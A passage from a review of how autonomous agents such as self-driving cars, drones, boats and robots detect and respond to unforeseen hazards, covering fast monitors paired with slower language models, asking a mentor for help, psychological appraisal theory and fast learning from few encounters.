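| Wind pushes the agent off course | 8 | 61,000 | 1,700 | 1 | 198,100 |
| Hurdles block a running robot | 10 | 74,300 | 68,900 | 5 | 128,900 |
| Two kitchen tasks instead of one | 8 | 79,900 | 59,300 | 6 | 112,500 |

QWALE did better in every case, but it was still too slow for an emergency. At 20 steps a second, its average times would range from 37 minutes to over an hour. Recovery was sometimes much quicker, as the median time in the wind would be 85 seconds.

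Chen and colleagues also assumed that the agent could recover from any mistake. Wray and colleagues criticise this assumption and warn that returning to familiar states may interfere with the mission. This warning applies less to QWALE, which completed the original task in 35 of 40 trials.

### Improvising an emergency response

*An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* tests a way to improvise without knowing what the danger is. It relies on the reconstruction error of camera images, which rises when an image is unlike the training data. The emergency module fits a curve to the last 15 errors and extends it seven steps ahead. If at least the last three predicted errors exceed a threshold, the module takes control for 30 steps:

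1. It chooses a combination of throttle, brake and steering, and measures how fast the error then rises or falls.
2. It updates its estimate of how each possible action affects that rate, and how uncertain the estimate is.
3. It chooses the next action, favouring those that look promising or whose effects are uncertain. Older measurements count for less.
4. After about five steps, it stops favouring uncertain actions and concentrates on what has worked best.

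This procedure, Bayesian optimisation, is useful when an agent can try only a few actions. Here it uses about 30 data points and takes less than two seconds. The module tries to slow the growth of the error because reducing the error may be impossible. If a car cannot steer around an obstacle, for instance, the error will rise as the car approaches, but braking will slow the rise.

The researchers tested the module in the CARLA driving simulator with nine arrangements of stationary obstacles, including a vending machine and a motorcycle. At 20 km/h, the car avoided a collision in 71 per cent of runs with the module, 24 per cent with random actions and none with no action. At 30 km/h, the figures were 69, 25 and zero per cent, but the researchers triggered the response by hand in those runs.

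The researchers did not compare the module with a fixed rule of braking hard. The module detected obstacles at an average distance of about 8 metres. At 20 km/h, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 2.2 metres, so the fixed rule would probably have done better. The researchers say they were demonstrating a general principle, not trying to build the best collision-avoidance system.

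The principle also has a weakness, because a familiar view is not always a safe one. The error fell when the car turned and the obstacle left the camera's view, so a car could also reduce its error by swerving towards a lane that looks ordinary but has a vehicle coming up from behind.

### Two-speed designs: hold safely while a slower model thinks

A large language model can often interpret an anomaly, but it may take several seconds to answer. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots whose models turn images and instructions into movements, warns that the time spent on a diagnosis may itself cause a collision. In a two-speed design, a fast monitor runs continuously and calls the slower model only when something looks unusual. Ideally, the robot does something safe while it waits for the slower model's answer.

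An early example is AESOP, which Sinha and colleagues built for drones in 2024. It has three parts:

- **Fast monitor:** an object detector describes the scene in words, and a small language model turns the description into a list of numbers called an embedding. The monitor compares this with embeddings from normal operation, up to 20 times a second. It raises an alarm if the closest matches are worse than for 95 per cent of normal scenes.
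- **Planner:** the drone plans a route to its goal and routes to several safe areas, such as an empty field. The routes to the safe areas share the same actions for the first K steps, where K is the longest the slow model should take. After an alarm, the drone follows these shared steps, so every safe area is still within reach when the answer comes. This usually makes it slow down.
- **Slow model:** a large language model decides whether the anomaly is harmless. If so, the drone carries on. If not, the model chooses a safe area.

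In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP always reached the safe area that the language model chose. An earlier planner that prepared fallbacks but did not allow for the model's delay succeeded in 23 per cent, and the planner that waited for danger succeeded in 15 per cent. In a test with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered an alarm. The language model classified the keyboard as harmless, and the drone landed as planned.

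The 100 per cent figure does not measure whether the language model made the right choice. In a separate test on written scenarios, GPT-4 recognised 89 per cent of dangerous anomalies and wrongly called for a fallback in 10 per cent of harmless ones.

AESOP's guarantee also depends on the answer arriving within K steps. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds, but in the tests with drone hardware GPT-3.5 took an average of 3.1 seconds and GPT-4 took 18.9. At the simulated drone's average speed of 2.5 metres per second, it would fly about 47 metres in 18.9 seconds. A drone can hover while it waits, but many vehicles cannot stop so easily.

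One way to shorten the wait is to do the slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) does this with FORTRESS, a successor to AESOP. During normal operation, a model that processes images and text looks for places that fit a general description, such as an empty flat roof, and the robot stores their coordinates. Another model lists broad dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". After an alarm, an embedding model checks whether places along a possible route resemble a listed danger, and a planner looks for a path that avoids the places that do. FORTRESS can, for example, treat a ladder as safe but avoid a person standing on one.

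Ganai and colleagues tested how well FORTRESS recognised hazards in descriptions of scenes for boats, road vehicles and a real four-legged robot. Its best balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hazardous and on safe scenes) was 97 per cent for boats, 90 per cent for road vehicles and 90 per cent for the robot. Asking a language model on the spot gave at most 83, 86 and 87 per cent respectively. But a different embedding model gave the best result for each. The one that scored 97 per cent for boats scored only 73 per cent for the robot, and engineers would not know in advance which to choose.

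FORTRESS relies on the assumption that dangers fall into a limited number of broad categories, however much they vary in detail. If so, a robot can prepare for events that nobody has specifically foreseen. But it may still miss a danger that fits none of the listed categories or that its object detector cannot describe.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) adapts the two-speed approach to boats. Draft International Maritime Organization rules would require an autonomous vessel operating outside its intended conditions to enter a fallback state and notify its operator, who must be able to take control immediately. The paper's system, Semantic Lookout, marks several short routes on a camera image, keeping only those that stay on water. A vision-language model then chooses one or has the boat hold its position.

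In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under 10 seconds interpreted the scenes almost as well as slower ones. When there was a fire, the system kept the boat further away than methods based only on geometry. The researchers also tested the whole sequence on the water, including the handover to a person. A ten-second delay may be acceptable for a slow boat that can hold its position, but not for a car.

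The holding action matters because an agent can take too long to classify an anomaly. The small robot in *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) took an average of 20 seconds, and up to 51. Slow answers typically came after the robot had already acted. Even so, 73 per cent of the people surveyed said the detection helped them feel safer, so a feeling of safety is poor evidence that such a system works.

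HD-Guard, the household monitor in *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), has a fast model that checks the scene five times a second and can raise a "yellow alert" while a slower model investigates. In two examples, the slower model took 3.1 and 4.8 seconds to order a halt. The early warning gave it more time to analyse the scene, but in the first example the robot kept working during the alert, so it was no safer in the meantime.

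Some newer monitors predict the result of an action before the robot carries it out. *Foresight* (2026) uses a world model to do this in about 0.18 seconds, but on a powerful data-centre processor. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) combine such a prediction with a detector of current risk. They report a good balance between accuracy and early warning in simulation and with real robots. The detector learns from successful and failed attempts, so it may miss a kind of failure absent from those examples.

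*Vision-Language-Action Safety* also describes a monitor that responds in under 0.1 seconds and can make a robot retrace its movements to an earlier state. Retracing can often move a robot arm away from an obstacle, but it cannot reverse effects such as a spilled drink.

### Asking a human for help

An agent that does not know which action is safe can ask someone who does. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when asking can prevent irreversible mistakes. At each step in their model, the agent either acts by itself or asks a mentor and takes the mentor's action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of avoiding it throughout. An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step therefore has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding it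 over 1,000 steps.

The agent should not try unknown actions to see what happens, so it has to apply the mentor's advice to similar situations. The researchers assume that this works to a certain degree:

|safety of the mentor's action for x − safety in x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here x is the current situation, x′ is an earlier one, and L is a constant. The more alike the situations are, the less the agent risks by reusing the advice.

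This is not always enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help on an ever smaller share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common types of situation, and advice about one type is no help with the others. If the agent faces a million situations but asks only 1,000 questions, it has to guess for at least 9,000 types, or about 900,000 situations. With two possible actions, about half of those guesses, or 450,000, will be wrong. In their construction, with L equal to 1, each wrong guess has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the agent with about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

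The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known set that is simple enough to learn. It follows its best guess at that policy and occasionally asks the mentor at random times. It also asks whenever the situation is too different from all those in which the mentor recommended the action the agent is about to take. Over time, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both fall towards zero.

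This may take an impractically long time. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the agent asks a question on at most a share T<sup>−1/(4n+2)</sup> of steps, where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. After a million steps, this upper bound is 10 per cent for one dimension and 72 per cent for ten. Halving the bound with ten dimensions would take about four trillion times as many steps. A real agent might need far fewer questions, because the bound covers the worst case.

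*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that must also perform their task well while their actions permanently change what happens next. In the paper's example, one of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent with no prior knowledge cannot work out which is which, but a mentor may be able to tell it.

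Both proofs assume that the mentor's answer arrives before the agent has to act. In practice, people may be too slow. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that a person may need more than 20 seconds to take control of a highly automated inland vessel, even in a simplified scenario. Survey results suggest that it may take minutes on merchant ships. Another study they cite found that people performed worse when supervising three vessels than one. Waymo's queue of requests during the San Francisco blackout shows that the delay can become much worse when many vehicles need help at once.

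A safe holding action can make it realistic to assume that an agent will get an answer before its next risky decision, because it can postpone that decision while it waits. Without one, the agent may have to act before help arrives. It also has to recognise that it needs help, and a car whose sensors cannot distinguish lava from rock would have no reason to ask.

### Does any approach meet all eight requirements?

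Wray and colleagues conclude that no existing approach meets all the requirements. They base this on an analysis of published methods, not an experiment, and do not define a score that would count as meeting each requirement. In their view, the closest approaches include agents that identify the type of novelty and then choose whether to replan, change their priorities or update their world model. But these agents do not consider how much time they have to respond, which may be a minute or only half a second for the same type of event.

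Their review does not cover AESOP or FORTRESS, which address several of these objections.

| Requirement | How far AESOP and FORTRESS meet it |
|---|---|
| Survive | AESOP always reached the chosen safe area in simulation, but the choice itself could be wrong |
| Irreversible effects | AESOP checks that the robot can still reach its fallback options |
| Long tasks with several goals | The drone tests of AESOP involved a single short delivery or landing task |
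| Partial observation | Language models can infer some dangers from context, but not from facts missing from the observations |
| Open world | FORTRESS can find new safe places, but neither system learns new skills |
| Speed | Both separate quick reactions from slow reasoning, but AESOP needs a limit on the delay in advance |
| Carrying on | AESOP resumes its task if the anomaly is harmless and otherwise diverts to a safe area |
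| Improvement | Neither system includes a way to learn from the event |

Wray and colleagues' conclusion therefore still holds for these two systems, but the largest gaps are now in learning and long tasks rather than in speed. One improvement that could be fairly simple, suggested by Sinha and colleagues, is for a robot to learn from the slow model's assessments, so that a harmless object such as the keyboard would not trigger the slow model again. Building an agent that can decide for itself whether to hold, replan, improvise or ask for help may be harder, because the designers of most of these systems fixed that choice in advance.

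## Can human-style appraisal help an agent choose its response?

Most of the systems in the previous section respond to an alarm in a way their designers chose in advance. People choose among several responses, often within seconds and before they understand what has happened. Appraisal theory, a family of psychological theories about what causes emotions, offers one explanation. According to these theories, a person quickly evaluates an event on a few general dimensions, such as whether it was expected, whether it helps or harms their goals, and whether they can do anything about it. These evaluations shape what the person feels and is inclined to do.

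The same event can therefore lead to different reactions. *The Emotion Process* (Scherer and Moors, 2019) describes an unpublished survey of more than 3,000 working adults who imagined overhearing two friends say unpleasant things about them at a party. About 43 per cent said they would feel anger, 38 per cent sadness, 24 per cent contempt and 14 per cent good humour (people could give more than one answer). Real reactions might differ from imagined ones, but no theory that ties each event to one emotion could explain such a spread.

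### Which dimensions do people use?

Ira Roseman proposed an influential list in 1984, which Roseman, Spindel and Jose (1990), in *Appraisals of Emotion-Eliciting Events*, restated and tested. It has five dimensions:

- whether the event is consistent with the person's motives
- whether the motive is to gain a reward or avoid a punishment
- whether the outcome is certain, uncertain or completely unknown
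- whether circumstances, another person or the self caused the event
- whether the person feels weak or strong in the situation.

The theory predicts an emotion for each combination. If circumstances threaten someone's goals and the outcome is uncertain, it predicts fear if they feel weak and frustration if they feel strong. If an event is so uncertain that its outcome is unknown, it predicts surprise. To test these predictions, the researchers asked people to recall times when they had felt particular emotions and to rate the events that caused them. The ratings supported many of the predicted links, including those for power, but the researchers had to revise others.

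Klaus Scherer's theory uses more dimensions and puts them in order. *Cognitive Appraisal Theory*, a chapter of a university textbook, describes four stages:

1. **Relevance:** is the event sudden, unfamiliar, unpredictable or unpleasant, and does it matter to me?
2. **Implications:** what is likely to happen, does it help or block my goals, and how urgently must I respond?
3. **Coping potential:** can anyone influence the event, can I, and could I adjust if not?
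4. **Normative significance:** is the event compatible with my own standards and those of my social group?

Scherer distinguishes control (whether anyone could influence an event) from power (whether the person facing it could). A kitchen fire is controllable, but someone without an extinguisher may have little power over it. In his predictions, which Roseman and colleagues reproduce, fear and rage both follow a sudden, unpredictable event that blocks a goal and calls for a quick response. Fear goes with very low power, while rage goes with high power and the belief that somebody caused the event on purpose.

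This order would help an agent with little time, because the agent could ignore irrelevant events without working out whether it can cope with them. *Temporal dynamics of event-related potentials related to goal conduciveness and power appraisals* (2013) tested one step of the order with a gambling task. After each bet, the screen showed players the result (a win, a loss or breaking even) and, at the same time, what they could do about it. An early brain wave, the feedback-related negativity, varied with the result. The later P300 (called the P3 in the missile experiment) varied with both the result and the player's options. This fits Scherer's order, but the test covers only two of his checks and used a situation that the players understood well.

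### From appraisal to action

Appraisal theorists also propose that appraisals produce action tendencies, which are states of readiness to act in a certain way. The evidence that Scherer and Moors review is much stronger for some links than for others.

Novel or unexpected events, and events relevant to a person's goals, draw attention and encourage exploration, which agrees with research on the orienting response. There is also much evidence that people tend to approach what they find positive and avoid what they find negative. For example, they are usually faster and more accurate when told to approach positive pictures and avoid negative ones than when the instructions are reversed. Some researchers suspect that this difference arises partly because the words themselves are positive ("approach") and negative ("avoid"). Negative events can also lead to aggression or attempts at repair.

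Control matters most for an agent that has to decide between acting and getting away, but the evidence on it is mixed. In early experiments, animals and people who had experienced shocks or noise that they could not stop later made less effort, even when effort would have helped. This suggests that low control leads to passivity. But in a 1976 study, people solving maths problems under loud noise were more aggressive when they had little control over the noise. Wortman and Brehm had already suggested that people resist while they still expect to regain control and give up as failures accumulate, which would reconcile such results. Scherer and Moors say there is little direct experimental evidence that expected control decides between aggression and avoidance. An engineer therefore cannot simply take from psychology a table of which response suits which appraisals.

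### Do appraisals come before emotions?

Most of the evidence on appraisals comes from what people report afterwards, and people may invent explanations for feelings they already have. Roseman and colleagues raised a related problem with earlier studies, which asked people what they were thinking during an emotion. Someone who feels disgust may try to look away, for instance, even though looking caused the disgust. Roseman and colleagues therefore asked instead about the events that led to each emotion, which is a better question, though the answers still depend on memory.

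Robert Zajonc argued in 1980 that people can like or fear something before they have thought about it. Richard Lazarus replied that appraisal need not be slow or conscious. More recent theorists have moved away from a simple sequence of appraisal followed by emotion. In *Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, Moors, Ellsworth and Scherer treat appraisal as one component of an emotional episode, alongside bodily changes, movement and readiness to act. Scherer and Moors expect these components to influence appraisal in turn, so that a racing heart may make a situation seem more threatening.

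Engineers can use the appraisal dimensions without settling this dispute, because an artificial agent does not need emotions to calculate how urgent a situation is. But the dispute affects how strongly psychology supports using them. If people often act first and appraise afterwards, their fast responses are weaker evidence that appraisal is a good way to choose a response.

### Recognition and simple rules under time pressure

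Two other lines of research explain how people can choose quickly without appraising a situation on every dimension. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about decisions they had made at fires. In about four-fifths of 156 decisions, the commanders recognised the kind of situation they were in, which brought a typical action to mind, and they did not compare it with other options. If they had time, they imagined carrying out the action and changed or rejected it only if they foresaw a problem. Klein called this the recognition-primed decision model.

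Recognition depends on experience, but it can help even with unfamiliar events, as one of Klein's best-known cases shows. A fire lieutenant was spraying water at what seemed an ordinary kitchen fire. The fire did not respond as he expected, and the room was too hot and too quiet. He ordered his crew out without knowing why, and the floor soon collapsed because the main fire was in a basement he did not know existed. His experience gave him precise expectations, and when they failed he chose a response that would be safe under many explanations. This evidence is limited because Klein relied on commanders' memories of their own decisions, and a commander who left a building that turned out to be safe would be less likely to tell the story.

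Gerd Gigerenzer, another psychologist, studied simple rules that he calls "fast and frugal" heuristics. One of them, take-the-best, chooses between two options by checking one piece of information at a time, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first that favours either option. In 1999, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared it on 20 real prediction problems with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the information together. Regression was right slightly more often on the known data (77 per cent against 75), but take-the-best did better on new data (71 per cent against 68), probably because chance patterns in the known data affected it less. Rieskamp and Hoffrage found in 2008 that people under time pressure looked at less information, and that simple rules of this kind predicted their choices better.

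These results are a good reason not to assume that faster decisions are worse. However, the new data in the 1999 comparison came from the same environments as the known data. An unfamiliar event may change which information is reliable, and a rule that checks only one fact cannot detect this. An agent with several fast rules and a slow planner also needs a way to choose among them, which appraisals could provide.

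### How have researchers computed appraisals?

Jonathan Gratch and Stacy Marsella published a computer model of appraisal, later called EMA, in 2004. They designed it for simulated people in training exercises, such as a soldier who has to deal with an injured child. Each simulated person has a record of past events, current beliefs and plans, with a probability and a value for each possible outcome. EMA derives appraisals from this record, including how desirable and how likely an outcome is, who deserves blame or credit, and whether the simulated person can change it.

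Simple rules then turn the appraisals into emotions. An undesirable outcome that may happen produces fear, and one that has happened produces distress. The strength of the emotion is the outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so a loss of 100 with a probability of 0.6 produces fear with a strength of 60. The simulated person may respond to the emotion by acting, making a new plan or looking for information, but they may also give up the goal or decide that the threat is unlikely. People do these things too, but a rescue robot should not decide that a fire is unlikely just to reduce its fear.

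In 2005, Gratch and Marsella compared EMA with a standard clinical questionnaire about how people's emotions and coping change during stressful episodes. They judged that EMA did quite well and identified where it needed work. The comparison tested whether EMA resembles people, but did not test whether its choices are good.

In 2009, Robert Marinier, John Laird and Richard Lewis built appraisals into Soar, a cognitive architecture that Laird had helped to create. A cognitive architecture is a fixed framework of memories and decision processes in which researchers build agents. Their agents appraised each situation on many of Scherer's dimensions and combined the results into a feeling, whose strength was the average of most appraisals multiplied by a surprise factor:

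surprise factor = (1 − P) × (1 − D) + P × D

P is the probability the agent assigned to its predicted outcome, and D is how far the observation differed from the prediction. Both range from 0 to 1. If the agent was confident and wrong, with P and D both 0.9, the factor is 0.82. If it was equally confident but right, with a D of 0.1, the factor is 0.18, and the same event produces a much weaker feeling.

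The researchers demonstrated the model in a button-pressing task and a simple simulated grid. In related work, Marinier and Laird used the feeling as a reward, and their agent learned a maze faster than an agent rewarded only at the goal. These experiments show that a general agent can compute appraisals and benefit from them. But the agent's world was small, and its designers had provided the features it needed to appraise.

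### The proposal: appraise, then decide how to decide

Wray and colleagues propose using appraisals to meet their requirements for responding to unfamiliar events. Their design adds two steps to the agent loop:

1. While the agent carries on with its task, appraisal processes evaluate the situation on dimensions such as novelty, urgency, pleasantness, conduciveness to goals, and control. The agent adds the results to its description of the situation, next to features such as speed and lane position.
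2. Metareasoning, or reasoning about how to decide, uses the appraisals to select or change the agent's decision strategy. It might choose to flee at once, apply a quick rule, explore to learn more, or make a careful plan.

The appraisal dimensions are the same for every task, but their values depend on the task, since the same object may help one goal and block another. A car and an underwater vehicle share few features, yet both can be short of time or unable to influence what is happening. The agent could therefore know in general what to do when a situation is urgent and hard to control, even if it knows nothing about the particular situation.

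Wray and colleagues also explain how each requirement might be met. The agent would identify serious threats by its low control over them, and urgency would determine how long it can think. After the event, metareasoning could start a review from which the agent might learn. Some of these arguments are weak. For example, knowing that an action is irreversible does not give the agent a reversible alternative.

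### One unfamiliar object, five responses

Wray and colleagues give no worked example, so consider a self-driving car that meets a crumpled silver object about a metre wide. The car has never encountered such an object and cannot classify it. When the car is moving, it travels at 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to stop, as in the earlier braking example.

| Situation | Time left to decide | What the car can influence | Suitable response |
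|---|---|---|---|
| The object is 150 metres ahead on an empty road | 5.5 seconds before it must brake | It can stop, steer or continue | Explore: slow down and look more closely |
| The object is 30 metres ahead and the next lane is free | None, as it is too late to stop | It can steer around the object | Act: steer at once |
| The object is 30 metres ahead with traffic on both sides | None, as it is too late to stop | It can only reduce its speed | Act: brake as hard as possible |
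| The car has stopped in an alley that the object blocks | No limit | It cannot move the object | Plan: find another route, or ask for help |
| The car has stopped and the object is rolling towards it from 30 metres away at 5 metres per second | Less than 6 seconds | It cannot stop the object but can move away | Flee: reverse, if the road behind is clear |

The object is equally novel in all five cases, so an agent that chose its response by the type of novelty alone would respond the same way each time. A fixed default would be wrong in some of them. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) suggests that a self-driving car should slow down as soon as possible for a novel object. That is right in the third case, where braking halves the speed of the collision to 10 metres per second. In the second case, braking would make the car hit something it could have missed,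 and in the last, the car has already stopped and cannot slow down further. The paper adds that the car must work out which way a moving object is going, which would help it recognise the last case.

Urgency and control are useful here because the car can estimate them from distance, speed and free space without identifying the object. Whether the object matters is harder to judge. Swerving may be more dangerous than driving over a foil blanket but safer than driving over a piece of an engine. Even with appraisal, the car has to estimate whether the object matters, and it needs to be cautious when that estimate is poor.

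An agent's appraisals also depend on what it can detect and distinguish. A car that cannot distinguish lava from rock would appraise the lava as familiar and controllable. Appraisal might have been more helpful to the Waymo car in San Antonio, which had detected the water. Appraising whether it could get out again after driving in might have favoured stopping, though the car would have needed some knowledge of floods to do this.

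### Has anyone built it?

Wray and colleagues give no implementation and describe their central claim as a hypothesis. They list four open questions:

1. How should an agent compute each appraisal? Fixed processes would be fast and general, while processes that use the agent's knowledge could be more accurate. Theories of human appraisal suggest a mixture, but most computer models use only one kind.
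2. Which appraisals should lead to which decision strategies? The agent would have to learn this, and an important test is whether what it learns in one domain works in another.
3. Should appraisal run separately from the agent's ordinary reasoning, or be interleaved with it?
4. How can researchers create suitable test events, including events that the agent's features or sensors do not capture?

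Researchers have built parts of the proposal separately, but no title from 2025 or 2026 on Soar's *Publications* page mentions an implementation of the full proposal. Titles are weak evidence of what papers contain, and other groups may be working on the idea.

The closest precedent, published three years before the proposal, is Damgaard, Pedersen and Bak's *Escaping Local Minima Via Appraisal Driven Responses* (2022). It describes a decision mechanism that uses appraisals to switch a robot between exploring, pursuing a goal and backtracking. In two simulated applications, the mechanism helped robots get out of situations where their usual method made no progress. Appraisals can therefore select a robot's strategy, at least in those simulations. However, being stuck is a mild problem, because a stuck robot usually has time to try something else.

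Other agents use metareasoning without appraisals. *Towards life-long adaptive agents* describes an agent that compares what its plan predicts with what it observes. When an unknown object makes the plan fail, the agent uses metareasoning to set up a learning problem to find out how the object works. *Computational Metacognition*, by Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, presents an agent that monitors a record of its own reasoning to improve that reasoning. This agent is built in MIDCA, another cognitive architecture. Neither description mentions urgency as a factor in the agent's choice.

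On the third question, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* against a separate module for metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. In their design, each part of the agent reports on its own state, for instance that an observation was surprising or that a memory search failed, and the agent can use these reports in its ordinary reasoning. They note that Sigma, a related architecture, has something like a place for appraisals of desirability but that Soar does not, despite the work in 2009. Their proposal is also an untested framework. They acknowledge that urgent tasks can prevent an agent from reasoning about itself, which is a problem for any design that relies on metareasoning in an emergency. A designer could let the most urgent appraisals trigger a response directly and reserve metareasoning for the rest.

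Such agents are difficult to compare. Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 36 architectures that keep records of their own reasoning in *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*. They found no shared standards or benchmarks, and many groups had started again from human psychology instead of building on earlier systems.

### Do people cope as well as the proposal assumes?

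The proposal takes people as its model because, according to Wray and colleagues, human behaviour generally meets their requirements. One striking example is the picture that opens Marron and colleagues' paper, of motorists in Japan in 2011 who made U-turns and drove away when they met a tsunami wave. However, the picture is not evidence of how many people escaped.

In a 2004 paper, the survival psychologist John Leach used survivors' accounts and official reports from disasters at sea and in the air to describe people who froze when they could have escaped. He attributed the freezing to the time thinking takes. Someone who has already prepared a response can select it in about a tenth of a second, and choosing between several known responses takes one or two seconds. Creating a new response takes at least eight to ten seconds in good conditions and longer under threat. In a fast emergency,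 a person without a prepared response may not act before the chance to escape has passed. Leach inferred this from testimony and laboratory research on thinking, and nobody timed the victims. If he is right, people do worst in the situations for which Wray and colleagues want agents to imitate them.

Trained professionals also do worse when surprised. In a study published in 2017, Annemarie Landman and colleagues had 20 airline pilots practise in a flight simulator how to recover from a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The pilots knew the recovery procedure, having practised it shortly before, but they had more difficulty following it when a stall came unexpectedly than when they knew it was coming. A 2018 study by the same group found that pilots trained on varied and unpredictable problems did better in a surprise test than pilots whose training was predictable.

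Engineers can still use people as a model, but these findings narrow what they should copy. Wray and colleagues accept that some human resilience comes from a lifetime of knowledge and skills. Klein's commanders had many years of experience, and Landman's second study suggests that varied practice helps. Appraisal may contribute less to good human responses than experience does. It could even contribute to bad ones, since judging a threat to be urgent and uncontrollable may make people passive. A machine could appraise events on the same dimensions but use a better rule for choosing a response, such as never staying still by default when danger is approaching. It also avoids some of the limits behind Leach's figures, because a computer can check thousands of possible paths in a second if it has a usable model of the situation.

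### Could a learned policy or a language model do the same job?

A separate appraisal process may be unnecessary. An agent that learns from a wide variety of situations could learn to respond to urgency and control without anyone naming them. In reinforcement learning, the estimated value of a state already measures how good it is for the agent's goals, and a driving policy trained with collisions at many speeds will learn to brake earlier when the vehicle is moving faster. A language model's training text includes many descriptions of people in danger, and a designer can prompt the model to rate how urgent a situation is.

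*Adapting Like Humans* (2025) gives some support to this view. Its agent played three unfamiliar games and wrote reflections on how to reason about them. Early reflections were about what it needed to learn, such as the types of enemy, and later ones gave specific advice on how to play. The agent therefore moved from exploring to pursuing its goal as it learned more, which is one of the changes of strategy that appraisals are supposed to produce. However, these are selected cases from games, where mistakes do little harm.

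The argument for a separate process is that learned judgements may fail together with everything else the agent has learned. Research on single-life reinforcement learning found that value estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar states, so an agent that uses them to judge danger may be wrong in those states. A simple calculation of the time before a collision depends on fewer assumptions. Speed is another problem for language models, as the delays in the drone tests showed. Faster models reduce the delay, but the agent must still judge, before the model replies, whether it has time to wait.

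Language-model agents also seem to lack some of these judgements. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) argues that they have no low-effort way to judge how hard a task is, or which information is irrelevant to a change. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared ten older cognitive architectures with 50 modern agent systems and frameworks. They found systems that act on their uncertainty, for example by asking for help, but none that combined uncertainty with decisions about how much effort to spend, when to interrupt a task and when to stop. Their search was not exhaustive, and they report no independent check of how they classified the systems.

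The most direct evidence for separating the two jobs comes from *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), which compared two language-model agents with the same models and budget. In one, a separate process assessed progress and decided what to do next. In the other, a model directed the work from its own growing message history. The agent with separate control did better in every matched setting, and its advantage grew with the budget. This shows that how an agent directs its thinking can matter even when the model stays the same. But the tasks were long, and if the advantage shrinks with the budget, little of it may remain in an emergency that lasts two seconds.

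A fair comparison would give both kinds of agent the same unfamiliar object and change only the time available or the actions that could work, as in the example of the car. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) uses a similar method for written tasks. Each set starts with a task the agent can complete, then makes three small edits to create versions in which the agent should ask for clarification, request access or decline. An agent that responds the same way to every version has not judged its situation, even if it does well on one of them. The same design could test whether explicitly appraising urgency and control adds anything to what a policy or language model has already learned.

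## How can an agent correct its knowledge after a few encounters?

A self-driving car that swerves around an unfamiliar object will be just as unprepared for the next one unless it learns from the encounter. Wray and colleagues say an agent must improve after only a few exposures, far fewer than most machine learning methods require. People can often do this, partly because they usually have some prior knowledge to build on.

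### Why do people need so few tries?

In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues asked 40 people to play a simple platform game without instructions. The players finished in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 actions. A reinforcement-learning agent that earned extra reward for surprising outcomes needed about 4 million.

The researchers used another game to measure how much of this speed came from what people already knew. They redrew the game so that keys, ladders and enemies no longer looked like what they were. When all the familiar cues were gone, the average time rose from about 2 minutes to more than 20. Two very general assumptions were critical: that whatever stands out from the background is an object worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike.

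Most of an agent's knowledge usually still applies during an unfamiliar event. A driver who has never encountered lava still knows that glowing things are hot and that heat ruins tyres.

In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built an agent called EMPA that starts with some of the same knowledge. EMPA assumes that a game contains several types of object and that a short rule describes what happens when two types touch, such as one pushing, destroying or picking up the other. It looks for the rules that best explain events so far, moves towards objects whose effects it does not know, and plans with the rules it has. On 90 simple video games, it learned roughly as efficiently as people, within minutes of play. It can learn this fast because one collision may be enough to work out a rule for every object of the same type. But the game software gave EMPA a list of objects, so it did not have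 to find them in a picture.

Reinforcement learning has also become faster. DeepMind's DQN agent of 2015 practised the Atari game Frostbite for about 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a person who had practised for two hours. In 2021, an agent called EfficientZero, which plans with a learned world model, played 26 Atari games for two hours each and slightly exceeded the human score on the median game. Two hours of practice is still slow for an agent that has to respond to an emergency.

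Fast learning can also damage what a learner already knows, which in neural networks is called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network has learned that birds fly and fish swim, and someone then trains it intensively on penguins. The same connections store all these facts, so the changes that teach it about penguins also alter its answers about robins and salmon.

James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly used the penguin example in 1995 to explain why the brain might need two kinds of memory. According to their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus records each episode immediately and keeps it separate from others. The neocortex changes only slightly with each experience and gradually learns what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus later replays recent episodes, for example during sleep, so that the neocortex learns them alongside older knowledge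 instead of overwriting it.

The slow system can learn quickly when new information fits what it already contains. In a 2007 experiment by Dorothy Tse and colleagues, rats spent weeks learning where in an arena to find each flavour of food. They could then learn a new flavour and its place in a single trial, and they remembered it even when the researchers damaged the hippocampus two days later. This suggests that an agent with well-organised knowledge could safely add to it after one event, provided the event changes only a small part of that knowledge.

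### HYDRA: searching for a small change that explains what happened

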